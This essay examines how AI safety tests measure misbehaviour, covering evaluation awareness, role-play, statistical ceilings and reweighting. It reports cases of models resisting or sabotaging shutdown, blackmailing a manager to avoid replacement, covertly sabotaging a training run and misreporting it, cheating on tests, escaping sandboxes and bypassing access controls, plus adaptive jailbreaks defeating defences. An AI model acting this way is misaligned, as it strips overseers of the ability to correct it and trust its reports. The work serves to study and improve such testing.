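Misreading is easy to rule out in the main Gemini transcript. The project lead had already said the decision was final. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". It planted a file of zeros where the training job would load its data, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

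Role-play is harder to rule out. The system prompt described Gemini as the team's informal technical lead, and the chat history included fabricated messages in which Gemini objected to the experiment. The model may have been staying in character. Running the scenario without those messages would show how much they affected its behavior.

The runs also don't show whether suspecting a test affected Gemini's behavior. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs where it remarked that it might be in a test, and in four of the eight where it didn't. With so few runs, only a very large difference would be detectable, and a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

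### Anthropic's blackmail study

The 2026 scenarios follow up a 2025 Anthropic study. As The Decoder describes it, each model worked as an email agent with access to a company's confidential messages and no human oversight. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody told it to do harm, but Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was called off.

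Other developers' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

Misreading the scenario explains little, at least for Grok 3 Beta, which wrote in its reasoning that the plan was "risky and unethical" and then recommended it. The motive clearly mattered, because the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception, when the researchers removed the threats to them and their goals. This result fits a propensity for self-preservation, but it fits role-play equally well, because a story in which an AI facing shutdown discovers the manager's secret has an obvious next scene, and removing the threat removes that plot.

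A better test would keep the threat of shutdown and the secret but make blackmail useless, for instance by making the shutdown impossible to stop. A model trying to survive would then have no reason to blackmail anyone, but a model continuing the story might still do it.

Anthropic's account makes the distinction between playing a role and having a propensity less sharp. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. If a model learned from such text how a threatened AI behaves, and acts that way whenever a situation is similar enough, then it has a propensity for that behaviour even if it is also playing a role.

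Anthropic also ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Believing the situation was real may have made blackmail more likely. But Anthropic didn't assign the beliefs at random, so the model's reasoning could have led both to blackmail and to the statement that the situation was real. Both rates are also far below the 96% in the version without the question, so asking it, or some other difference between the versions, must have changed the behaviour.

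Heise reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail there. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) explains that the Claude 4 family was the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. Anthropic has since revised its safety training, which may have removed the blackmail. Newer models may also recognise the scenario, which the press has described many times.

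When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness in a 2026 experiment, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test therefore seems to account for some of the model's good behaviour. This recognition accounts for only a small part of the improvement since Opus 4 if the suppression was complete, but its effect could be larger if some awareness remained.

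The suppression might also have disturbed the model in other ways. In a discussion that Ivanov started on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubts that such interventions leave a model's performance intact and notes that any damage would be hard to measure. Researchers can check for such side effects by suppressing unrelated internal activity by the same amount. If that also increases blackmail, evaluation awareness isn't the explanation.

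### How recognisable tests are

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured how well a model can tell tests from real use. GPT-5.2 produced the transcripts, and a fresh copy of the model judged whether each one came from a test or from ordinary traffic. Monitors also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work. The table shows some of the results. The scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues aims of its own.

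| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |

The detector classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests for each of the six kinds of test. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to real conversations, a forecasting method they call deployment simulation. The detector flagged only 5.12% of the resulting transcripts as tests.

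GPT-5.2 could identify every reward-hacking test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. While working, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning. It also saw the complete transcript when asked to identify tests, whereas a model doing the task has to act on only the conversation so far.

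Anthropic checks whether a model recognizes a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema, this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages don't show whether the awareness made the choices better or worse.

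### Realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues use a measure of realism that doesn't depend on what the target writes about tests. They show a judge model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and ask which is the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for real use. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

Ordinary Petri audits of reward hacking in coding had an average win rate of 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the win rate to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking by the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not change significantly.

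Failing to detect a change in the hacking rate is only weak evidence that there was none, because each condition had just 50 audits, ten for each of five seeds. If the model hacked about half the time, 50 independent audits per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 28 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Audits from the same seed also resemble each other, which reduces the precision further. And the judge still recognised two in three audits, so the target had plenty of clues that it was being tested. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are being tested.

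Real materials help less when the story is implausible. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and realistic raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials brought it to 19.3%. *Propensity Inference* (2026) likewise found that Claude 4.5 models were more likely to suspect a test when their goals conflicted with people's, although the effect was at most about two to one. Testers can't easily remove such a conflict when it is what they want to study.

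Some real events also look staged. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. For a dangerous scenario, a better target than 50% may therefore be the rate at which real events of the same kind are judged real. A model in a real emergency might also conclude that nothing is at stake.

Later work has made audits more realistic by using more computation while they run. In a method called critique refinement, the auditor drafts each move, the target model criticises its realism, and the auditor revises it. The target then picks the more realistic version, and the process can repeat or run in parallel. This roughly tripled the win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and about halved how often the targets said they suspected a test. However, each further gain took a much larger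 increase in computation, and the win rate remained below 50%. A target could also give bad advice to keep its tests recognisable.

Testers can instead use the same computation for more turns and rollbacks. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, this produced more concerning behaviour in the worst branch but made the audits less realistic. Testers looking for any failure may prefer the extra branches, while realism is more useful to those who worry that the model behaves well only in tests.

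### Whether awareness hides failures or causes them

Testers often assume that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, so that the measured failure rate is too low. A little algebra shows what that assumption requires. Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, and $q'$ the share of similar real situations in which it does so by mistake. Suppose it fails with probability $f_T$ when it treats the situation as a test and $f_R$ when it treats it as real. Then

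$$\text{test failure rate} - \text{real failure rate} = (q-q')(f_T-f_R).$$

Suppose a model suspects a test in $q = 90\%$ of staged scenarios and $q' = 5\%$ of real ones. If it fails $f_T = 2\%$ of the time when it suspects a test and $f_R = 20\%$ of the time when it doesn't, its failure rate is 3.8% in the test and 19.1% in real use. If $f_T$ and $f_R$ are swapped, the rates are 18.2% in the test and 2.9% in real use. Detectors and realism win rates help estimate $q - q'$, but they don't show whether $f_T$ or $f_R$ is larger.

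Some experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being evaluated hides failures. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports work in which removing a model's reasoning about tests increased its covert behaviour. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also report more misaligned behaviour when evaluation awareness is reduced.

The effect of telling a model it is in a benchmark can change a lot from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a test using a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

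Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task with exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the main comparison covers a single environment, but it still gives reason to doubt that Fable 5.2's low average on honeypots will carry over to real work.

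Awareness of being tested can also cause a failure. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while being tested on finding obscure facts on the web, recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Ordinary research has no answer key to steal, so awareness caused the failure in these cases. In the experiments with critique refinement, more realistic audits produced slightly more concerning behaviour from two Claude models and slightly less from GPT-5.5. Those audits were also more gradual and less overt, so the changes can't all be attributed to awareness.

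Testers therefore can't know the direction of the bias in general. They can estimate it for one model and one behaviour by changing what the model believes and leaving the rest of the scenario alone, but they need to repeat the experiment for each new model, as Fable 5.1 and 5.2 show. If a model recognises every test, $q$ is 1 and the test measures only $f_T$, so running it more often can't reveal $f_R$.

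### What the model takes the test to be about

OpenAI's results show that the formula is too simple, because it treats all suspicion of a test alike. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. They compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

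A comparison like this can't alone show that the wrong ideas caused the failures, because the test cases may have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Telling them that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it.

SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was checking whether it respected warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that the same test was checking resistance to prompt injection.

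A plausible reason is that the two objectives call for opposite behaviour. An agent should obey a genuine warning it finds during a task but ignore an instruction an attacker has planted there. A model that expects an attack may mistake a genuine warning for a planted instruction. If so, the 18% mostly reflects misplaced caution rather than recklessness.

The 92% isn't the model's true success rate either, because stating the correct objective reminds the model to look for warnings, and a customer wouldn't normally give that reminder. The result shows that the model can respect warnings, but not how likely it is to do so without being reminded. The real-use decisions are better evidence of that, if they are as comparable as Hsu and Arnesen intended.

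A related possibility is that a model does whatever it believes its graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by instilling opposing beliefs about what graders reward and comparing the resulting behaviour. If the behaviour follows the belief, a good test score mainly shows that the model was right about what its graders reward.

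### Unclear instructions and the shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. They could allow the shutdown, or alter the shutdown script and keep working. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

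Many readers took this as evidence of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent the model from finishing them, but didn't specify which took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning was mostly about completing the task. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

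The result is strong evidence against a robust drive to survive, since such a drive should persist under a clearer instruction. The original 79 runs still matter because real users often write ambiguous instructions, and an agent that disables a safety control because nobody ranked its instructions is a hazard whatever the reason. But a misreading is much simpler to fix than a drive to survive would be.

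Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), found that ambiguous instructions didn't fully explain the behavior. Some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and in one configuration the rate reached 97%. The rate varied with how clear and emphatic the instruction was, and with whether the wording suggested self-preservation. The models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to carry more authority. Neither a misreading of priorities nor a stable wish to survive easily explains that.

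Prompts can affect other failure rates too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR adds that such rates may depend on the prompts in that software as well as on the model's propensities. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. That is hard to explain as an innocent misreading, but the prompt's wording could still have affected how hard the model tried to get a high score.

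### The comparison with ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticize research on AI scheming by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers reported striking cases, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan. But when Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that many of the signs imitated what the teachers had just signed.

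Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming. They say that researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack a control condition or a clear hypothesis, and have no agreed theory of what scheming is. Researchers also describe models with words such as "wants" and "pretends", and so assume a motive that the experiment was supposed to establish. The critique applies well to the shutdown tests, because a control condition with clearer instructions changed the conclusion within weeks.

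This objection is weaker against claims that a behaviour is possible, since one transcript is enough to prove those. Lynch and colleagues present their case studies as concrete examples that developers can measure and build safeguards against. They also compare similar runs. In one run of a fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 gave investors a misleading figure on a founder's behalf. In another, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send the notice, so a general inability to see the problem can't explain why it complied in the first.

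The objection to mental language is harder to apply consistently. Gemini wrote a plan to avoid alerting its colleagues, and its actions then matched the plan. Leaving the plan out of a description would make the behaviour harder to predict. Testers can't tell from the transcript whether Gemini "wanted" anything, but they can make the narrower claim that it hid its change from people who would have reversed it. They can then check whether it still does so without the invented history of objections.

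## Whether a worst-case test gives a ceiling

A tester who spends weeks inventing ways to make a model fail, and gets a failure rate of only 3%, may reasonably expect ordinary users to see fewer failures than that. This treats the test result as a ceiling, a number that the deployment rate will not exceed. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The test situations are at least as likely to make the model fail as any situation it meets in use.
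2. The model behaves in the test as it would outside it.
3. The count of failures is sound.

If all three are true, the deployment rate cannot exceed the test rate. Let $c$ be the failure rate in the test. When $p(x) \le c$ for every situation $x$ in use,

$$\sum_x w(x)\,p(x) \le c\sum_x w(x) = c,$$

because the shares $w(x)$ add up to 1. The appeal of the argument is that these shares drop out, so testers don't need to know what people use the model for.

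A test's average failure rate is not a ceiling, because some customers may see a higher rate. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and the model fails 30% of the time in one and never in the other nine. The average is 3%, but a customer whose work resembles the hard scenario will see failures 30% of the time. Testers could also halve the average by adding ten more scenarios that the model never fails. Using the rate from the worst scenario avoids both problems.

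In another respect, the argument assumes more than it needs. The deployment failure rate is an average, so it can stay below the test's rate even if a few situations are worse than the test, as long as the rest are much easier. On OpenAI's hard harassment prompts, GPT-5.5's failure rate was more than 300 times the estimate for ordinary traffic. With a margin that large, the test rate can still be a ceiling even if the premises are considerably off. This is the best defence of reading hard tests as ceilings, but it applies only to the average failure rate.

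### The worst case, the rate and the count

The worst-case failure rate is the highest value of $p(x)$ over all possible inputs. The deployment rate and the test rate are both averages of $p(x)$, so the worst case is a true ceiling on both. But a test gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If the model fails 60% of the time on some input, the worst case is at least 60%, and someone may still find an input on which the model always fails. Even a known worst case wouldn't show whether the test rate or the deployment rate is larger.

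Even a true ceiling on the failure rate can allow many failures. If at most 0.1% of conversations go wrong, 100 million conversations can still include 100,000 failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does.

For a disaster that must not happen even once, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure. A failure that occurs on average once in ten million conversations is almost certain to occur at least once in 100 million. Keeping the chance of any failure below 5% over that many conversations requires a rate below about one in two billion. By the rule of three, testers would need nearly six billion independent runs without a failure to show that the rate is that low.

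### Defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed sets of known attacks or fairly weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used attackers that adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power, and most of the success rates rose above 90%.

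An adaptive attacker raised the attack success rate against one defence from 2% to 96%. Two other defences had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The original 2% may have accurately measured how often the old attacks worked, but the adaptive attacker's success rate was 48 times higher, so 2% was not a ceiling on the worst case.

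The new figures are also only lower bounds. Against another defence, the attacker's success rate was 76% without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a human contest collectively succeeded in all of them. Their higher success rate may be partly due to the number of people trying.

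Nasr and colleagues conclude that tests cannot prove a defence robust. At most, a test can show that a defence survived a serious attempt to break it. A test covers only the attackers who took part, whereas a formal security claim in cryptography typically covers every attacker with limited computing power, including those nobody has thought of.

These results don't show how often the defences would fail in deployment. The researchers gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. If one conversation in 100,000 came from such an attacker, and 96% of those attacks succeeded, they would add about 0.001 percentage points to the deployment failure rate.

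### An untested one per cent

Suppose a model fails in 20% of the runs of a hard test. The test covers the kinds of request that make up 99% of use, and on real requests of those kinds, which are mostly milder, the model fails 0.1% of the time. The other 1% of use is something the testers never considered, such as long conversations in a language none of them speaks. There the model fails 60% of the time. The deployment rate is

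$$0.99\times 0.1\% + 0.01\times 60\% \approx 0.7\%.$$

The overall failure rate is well below the 20% ceiling, even though the premise about test situations is false. Of the roughly 700,000 failures in 100 million conversations, 600,000 would occur in the one million conversations in the untested language. Speakers of that language would face a 60% failure rate, three times the supposed ceiling. If their share of use grew from 1% to about a third, perhaps because the product launched in a new country, the overall rate would reach 20%.

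A low ceiling is much more fragile. If the test rate had been 0.5%, the same untested 1% would have pushed the deployment rate above it. In general, let $u$ be the share of use that the test doesn't cover, and let $c$ be a sound ceiling for the rest. The model might fail every time in the untested part, so the deployment rate could be as high as

$$(1-u)\,c + u.$$

If the tests missed 1% of real use ($u = 1\%$), a ceiling of 20% rises only to 20.8%, while a ceiling of 0.1% rises to 1.1%, eleven times as high. Ceilings based on high test rates therefore tend to be safe but uninformative. People would most like to rely on low test rates, but the ceilings these give depend almost entirely on how much of real use the tests missed.

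Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that unknown, severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such problems may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This difference in confidence seems right, because almost any broad test should reveal a pervasive problem, while a context-dependent one will show up only if somebody tests the relevant context.

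### A model that recognises every test

A model could recognise every test and behave perfectly in it, but fail in 5% of real situations of the same kind. Testers who ran it 1,000 times would see no failures and use the rule of three to put the true rate below 0.3%. With 100,000 runs, they would put it below 0.003%. The real rate would still be 5%, no matter how well they chose the scenarios or how accurately they counted failures.

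The ceiling argument can be partly defended, because this example only works if the model recognises almost every test. If the model mistook 10% of the tests for real situations, 100 of the 1,000 runs would show its ordinary behaviour, and the chance of seeing no failures in those runs would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If it mistook only 1% of the tests for real situations, the chance would be 60%. A long record without failures is therefore good evidence against hidden failures if the model often mistakes tests for real situations, but weak evidence if it almost never does.

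Some models may well be that hard to fool, since GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test transcript when asked. But a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. cheema notes that Anthropic encourages this in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. If a model were fully invariant, its ability to recognise every test would not weaken the ceiling argument.

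Invariance is hard to check because tests that the model always recognises can't establish it. Testers need to change what the model believes or observe it in actual use. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use and found that six models did worse in the tests, so the test failure rate would have served as a ceiling for those models and those decisions. Other models or behaviours could differ.

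### Counting errors that lower a ceiling

Some counting errors do less damage to a ceiling than to an estimate. If a judge wrongly flags good runs, the measured rate goes up, and a ceiling that is too high is still a ceiling. Missed failures are the real danger. When a judge catches only a share TPR of the failures and flags nothing in $n$ independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about

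$$\frac{3}{n\times\text{TPR}}.$$

If a judge misses half the failures, the measured failure rate is half the true rate, so the limit has to be doubled. The worst misses are likely to involve models that hide what they did, because the judge then has less evidence.

Testing without a product's safeguards also tends to make the measured failure rate too high, because the safeguards should stop some failures. That makes it safer to treat the measured rate as a ceiling, provided the product doesn't give the model tools or permissions that the test left out.

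A ceiling holds only for the unit the test counted. A ceiling on the failure rate per message doesn't limit the rate per conversation, and a ceiling for single attempts doesn't limit how likely an attacker is to succeed in a hundred attempts.

### Lower bounds on capability and on propensity

System cards often describe capability results as lower bounds, because better prompts, further training or better tools could bring out abilities that the test missed. METR (2026) tried to find an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. If the model had failed them all, METR could have inferred that it would also fail at harder tasks. But Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR reported that it could not set an upper bound with this set of tasks. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from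 Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Upper bounds on propensity are even harder to find. Software tasks have a rough order of difficulty, so a model that fails at one will probably fail at harder ones, but temptations have no such order. In the scenarios of Lynch and colleagues, Grok 4.3 altered company records far more often than it interfered with a training run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse. A model that behaves well in the scenario testers consider worst may therefore behave badly in one they consider mild.

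A propensity result is a lower bound only on how often a model misbehaves in the worst case. If a model sabotages its team in 60% of runs of a staged dispute, then, allowing for chance and judge error, it does so that often in at least one situation. The result doesn't mean that the model sabotages at least 60% of real projects, or even 60% of projects that involve a similar dispute.

The label is also simpler for capabilities, because a model that solves a new problem in a test has shown that it can. But a model that misbehaves in a test may have misunderstood the test's purpose, and might behave well in a real situation that looked the same to a person.

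### GPT-6 Astra's score of zero

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, reports a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

The tasks come from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which an agent must break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and hid a second flag in the surrounding test system, which the agent had no permission to attack. Reaching that flag takes about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. A well-aligned agent should leave the second flag alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail.

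OpenAI developed the test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. Earlier models misbehaved more severely than usual in that incident, and difficult ExploitGym problems were central to it.

In the system card, OpenAI gives Sol's rate at maximum reasoning effort as 55.4% and says that Astra legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without production safeguards. The difference between 48% and 55.4% would matter to someone who used 48% as a ceiling for Sol, though it hardly matters when comparing either figure with zero.

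Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its caveats. The test covers two planted services during unusually difficult challenges, so it is limited evidence about other tasks, and a result of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority. OpenAI also says it didn't build training environments to target this test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. This makes the result more impressive, because the general training seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar opportunity to overstep.

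The zero is also imprecise. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test, which implies at least about 400 runs. If there were 400 independent runs, the rule of three would put Astra's true rate on these tasks below about 0.75%. That limit would be higher if some runs repeated the same problems, and lower if there were more than 400 runs.

Other tests of whether Astra stays within its limits gave different results:

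| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard hacking tasks with a planted target | Attacking the planted target | 0% | 55.4% |
| Office work after a second model has blocked a command | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 0% | 5% |
| Office work after a warning or access error | Looking for a way around it | 19% | 64% |
| Simulated hacking tasks with internet access apparently left on | Malicious actions against outside targets | 12% (60 of 499) | not given |
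| The same tasks with a clearer ban on internet use | Malicious actions against outside targets | 0.4% (2 of 500) | not given |
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | Flag for serious misalignment | 0.063% | 0.135% |

The UK AI Security Institute ran the simulated hacking tasks with internet access. As in OpenAI's test, the agent faced a difficult challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and a forbidden shortcut was available. Astra's rate was 12% on these tasks and zero on OpenAI's test, so the zero was not a ceiling even for another test of the same general behaviour.

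The 12% rate isn't a reliable forecast either. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their scope.

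The replayed coding tasks are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misalignment. Astra does exceed its authority in such work, though rarely. In one flagged case, a user asked it to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal route was blocked, Astra got around the application's access controls and wrote directly to the database.

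The size of the improvement didn't carry over to the coding tasks either. Between Sol and Astra, the rate of attacks on the planted target fell from about half to zero, but serious flags on the coding tasks fell by only 53%. The true drop may be smaller, because the monitor judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 85.

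A small sample can also produce a failure rate of zero. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. Apollo says that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra often said it suspected a test.

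### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to giving a ceiling. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the rate as 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop from 39% is large, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, since an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 120,000 independent runs of each model.

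In ordinary work, a model can reach outside its sandbox only if the sandbox has a gap. If one session in 1,000 has such a gap and the model uses it 3.1% of the time, the rate across all sessions is 0.0031%. The test provides a gap every time, which is a specific reason to expect fewer failures of this kind in ordinary sessions.

The share of sessions with a usable gap also depends on the model. A model that is better at hacking can find gaps that a weaker one would miss, so a sandbox that is effectively closed to one model may not be closed to its successor. An outside tester had already seen the previous version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox flaw, and Mythos 5.2 is better still at finding bugs. Pogorelec reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

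Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, as a bad case, that it suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios and never misbehaved in those. All the failures would then come from the other 10%, where its failure rate would be 31%. The 3.1% would be far too low as a ceiling on how often the model uses a gap that it believes is real. But if one session in 1,000 has a gap, the rate across all sessions would be 0.031%, so 3.1% would still be a valid ceiling on the overall rate. There would be 310 escapes in a million sessions, compared with 31 if the model used 3.1% of the gaps.

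## Estimating rare failures from hard tests

The estimate for Mythos 5.2 is its failure rate in a staged situation (3.1%) multiplied by a guess at how often that situation arises (one session in 1,000). Statisticians call the general method importance weighting. It estimates the failure rate in deployment from a deliberately skewed test by weighting each result according to how common its situation is in use.

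### Reweighting a skewed test

Suppose testers draw prompt $x$ with probability $q(x)$, while it makes up a share $w(x)$ of real use. Let $F_i$ be 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i.$$

A prompt that is 500 times as common in the test as in use gets a weight of 1/500. On average, the weights exactly cancel the skew:

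$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{q(x)}\,p(x) = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x),$$

which is the deployment rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the testers repeated the whole test many times.

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests, which make up 99.9% of its use, and on 30% of hard cases, which make up the other 0.1%. Testers draw half of their prompts from each group.

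| Group | Share of use | Share of test | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution to deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Hard cases | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 30% | 0.03% |

The raw failure rate in this test is 15%. After reweighting it is 0.04%, about 375 times lower.

The test supplies the two failure rates, but the 0.1% share of hard cases has to come from another source. The deployment rate would be 0.31% if hard cases make up 1% of use, and 0.013% if they make up 0.01%.

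The calculation also assumes that the hard cases in the test resemble the hard cases in use. Testers who write their own cases tend to write severe ones. If the model fails on only 3% of the hard cases from real users, the deployment rate is again 0.013%, even though the testers correctly estimated the share of hard cases in use.

Weights can't correct for situations that are missing from the test. Suppose the model also fails half the time in another 0.1% of use, which the testers counted as ordinary but never sampled. The true failure rate in deployment is then about 0.09%, but the estimate stays at 0.04%. The method is unbiased only if every situation that can cause a failure in use has some chance of appearing in the test. A ceiling argument doesn't require knowing the shares of use, but it fails in much the same way when the test misses a situation.

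### How skewed the test should be

A test in which half the cases are hard estimates the failure rate only somewhat more precisely than a random sample of the same size. In 10,000 random conversations, this model would fail about four times, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, half the rate itself. A half-and-half test of the same size produces about 1,500 failures, nearly all on hard cases. But a single failure among the ordinary requests, which is quite likely, raises the estimate by 0.02 points, so the standard error falls only to 0.014 points.

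Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the best choice of $q(x)$. The estimate varies least when

$$q(x) \propto w(x)\sqrt{p(x)}.$$

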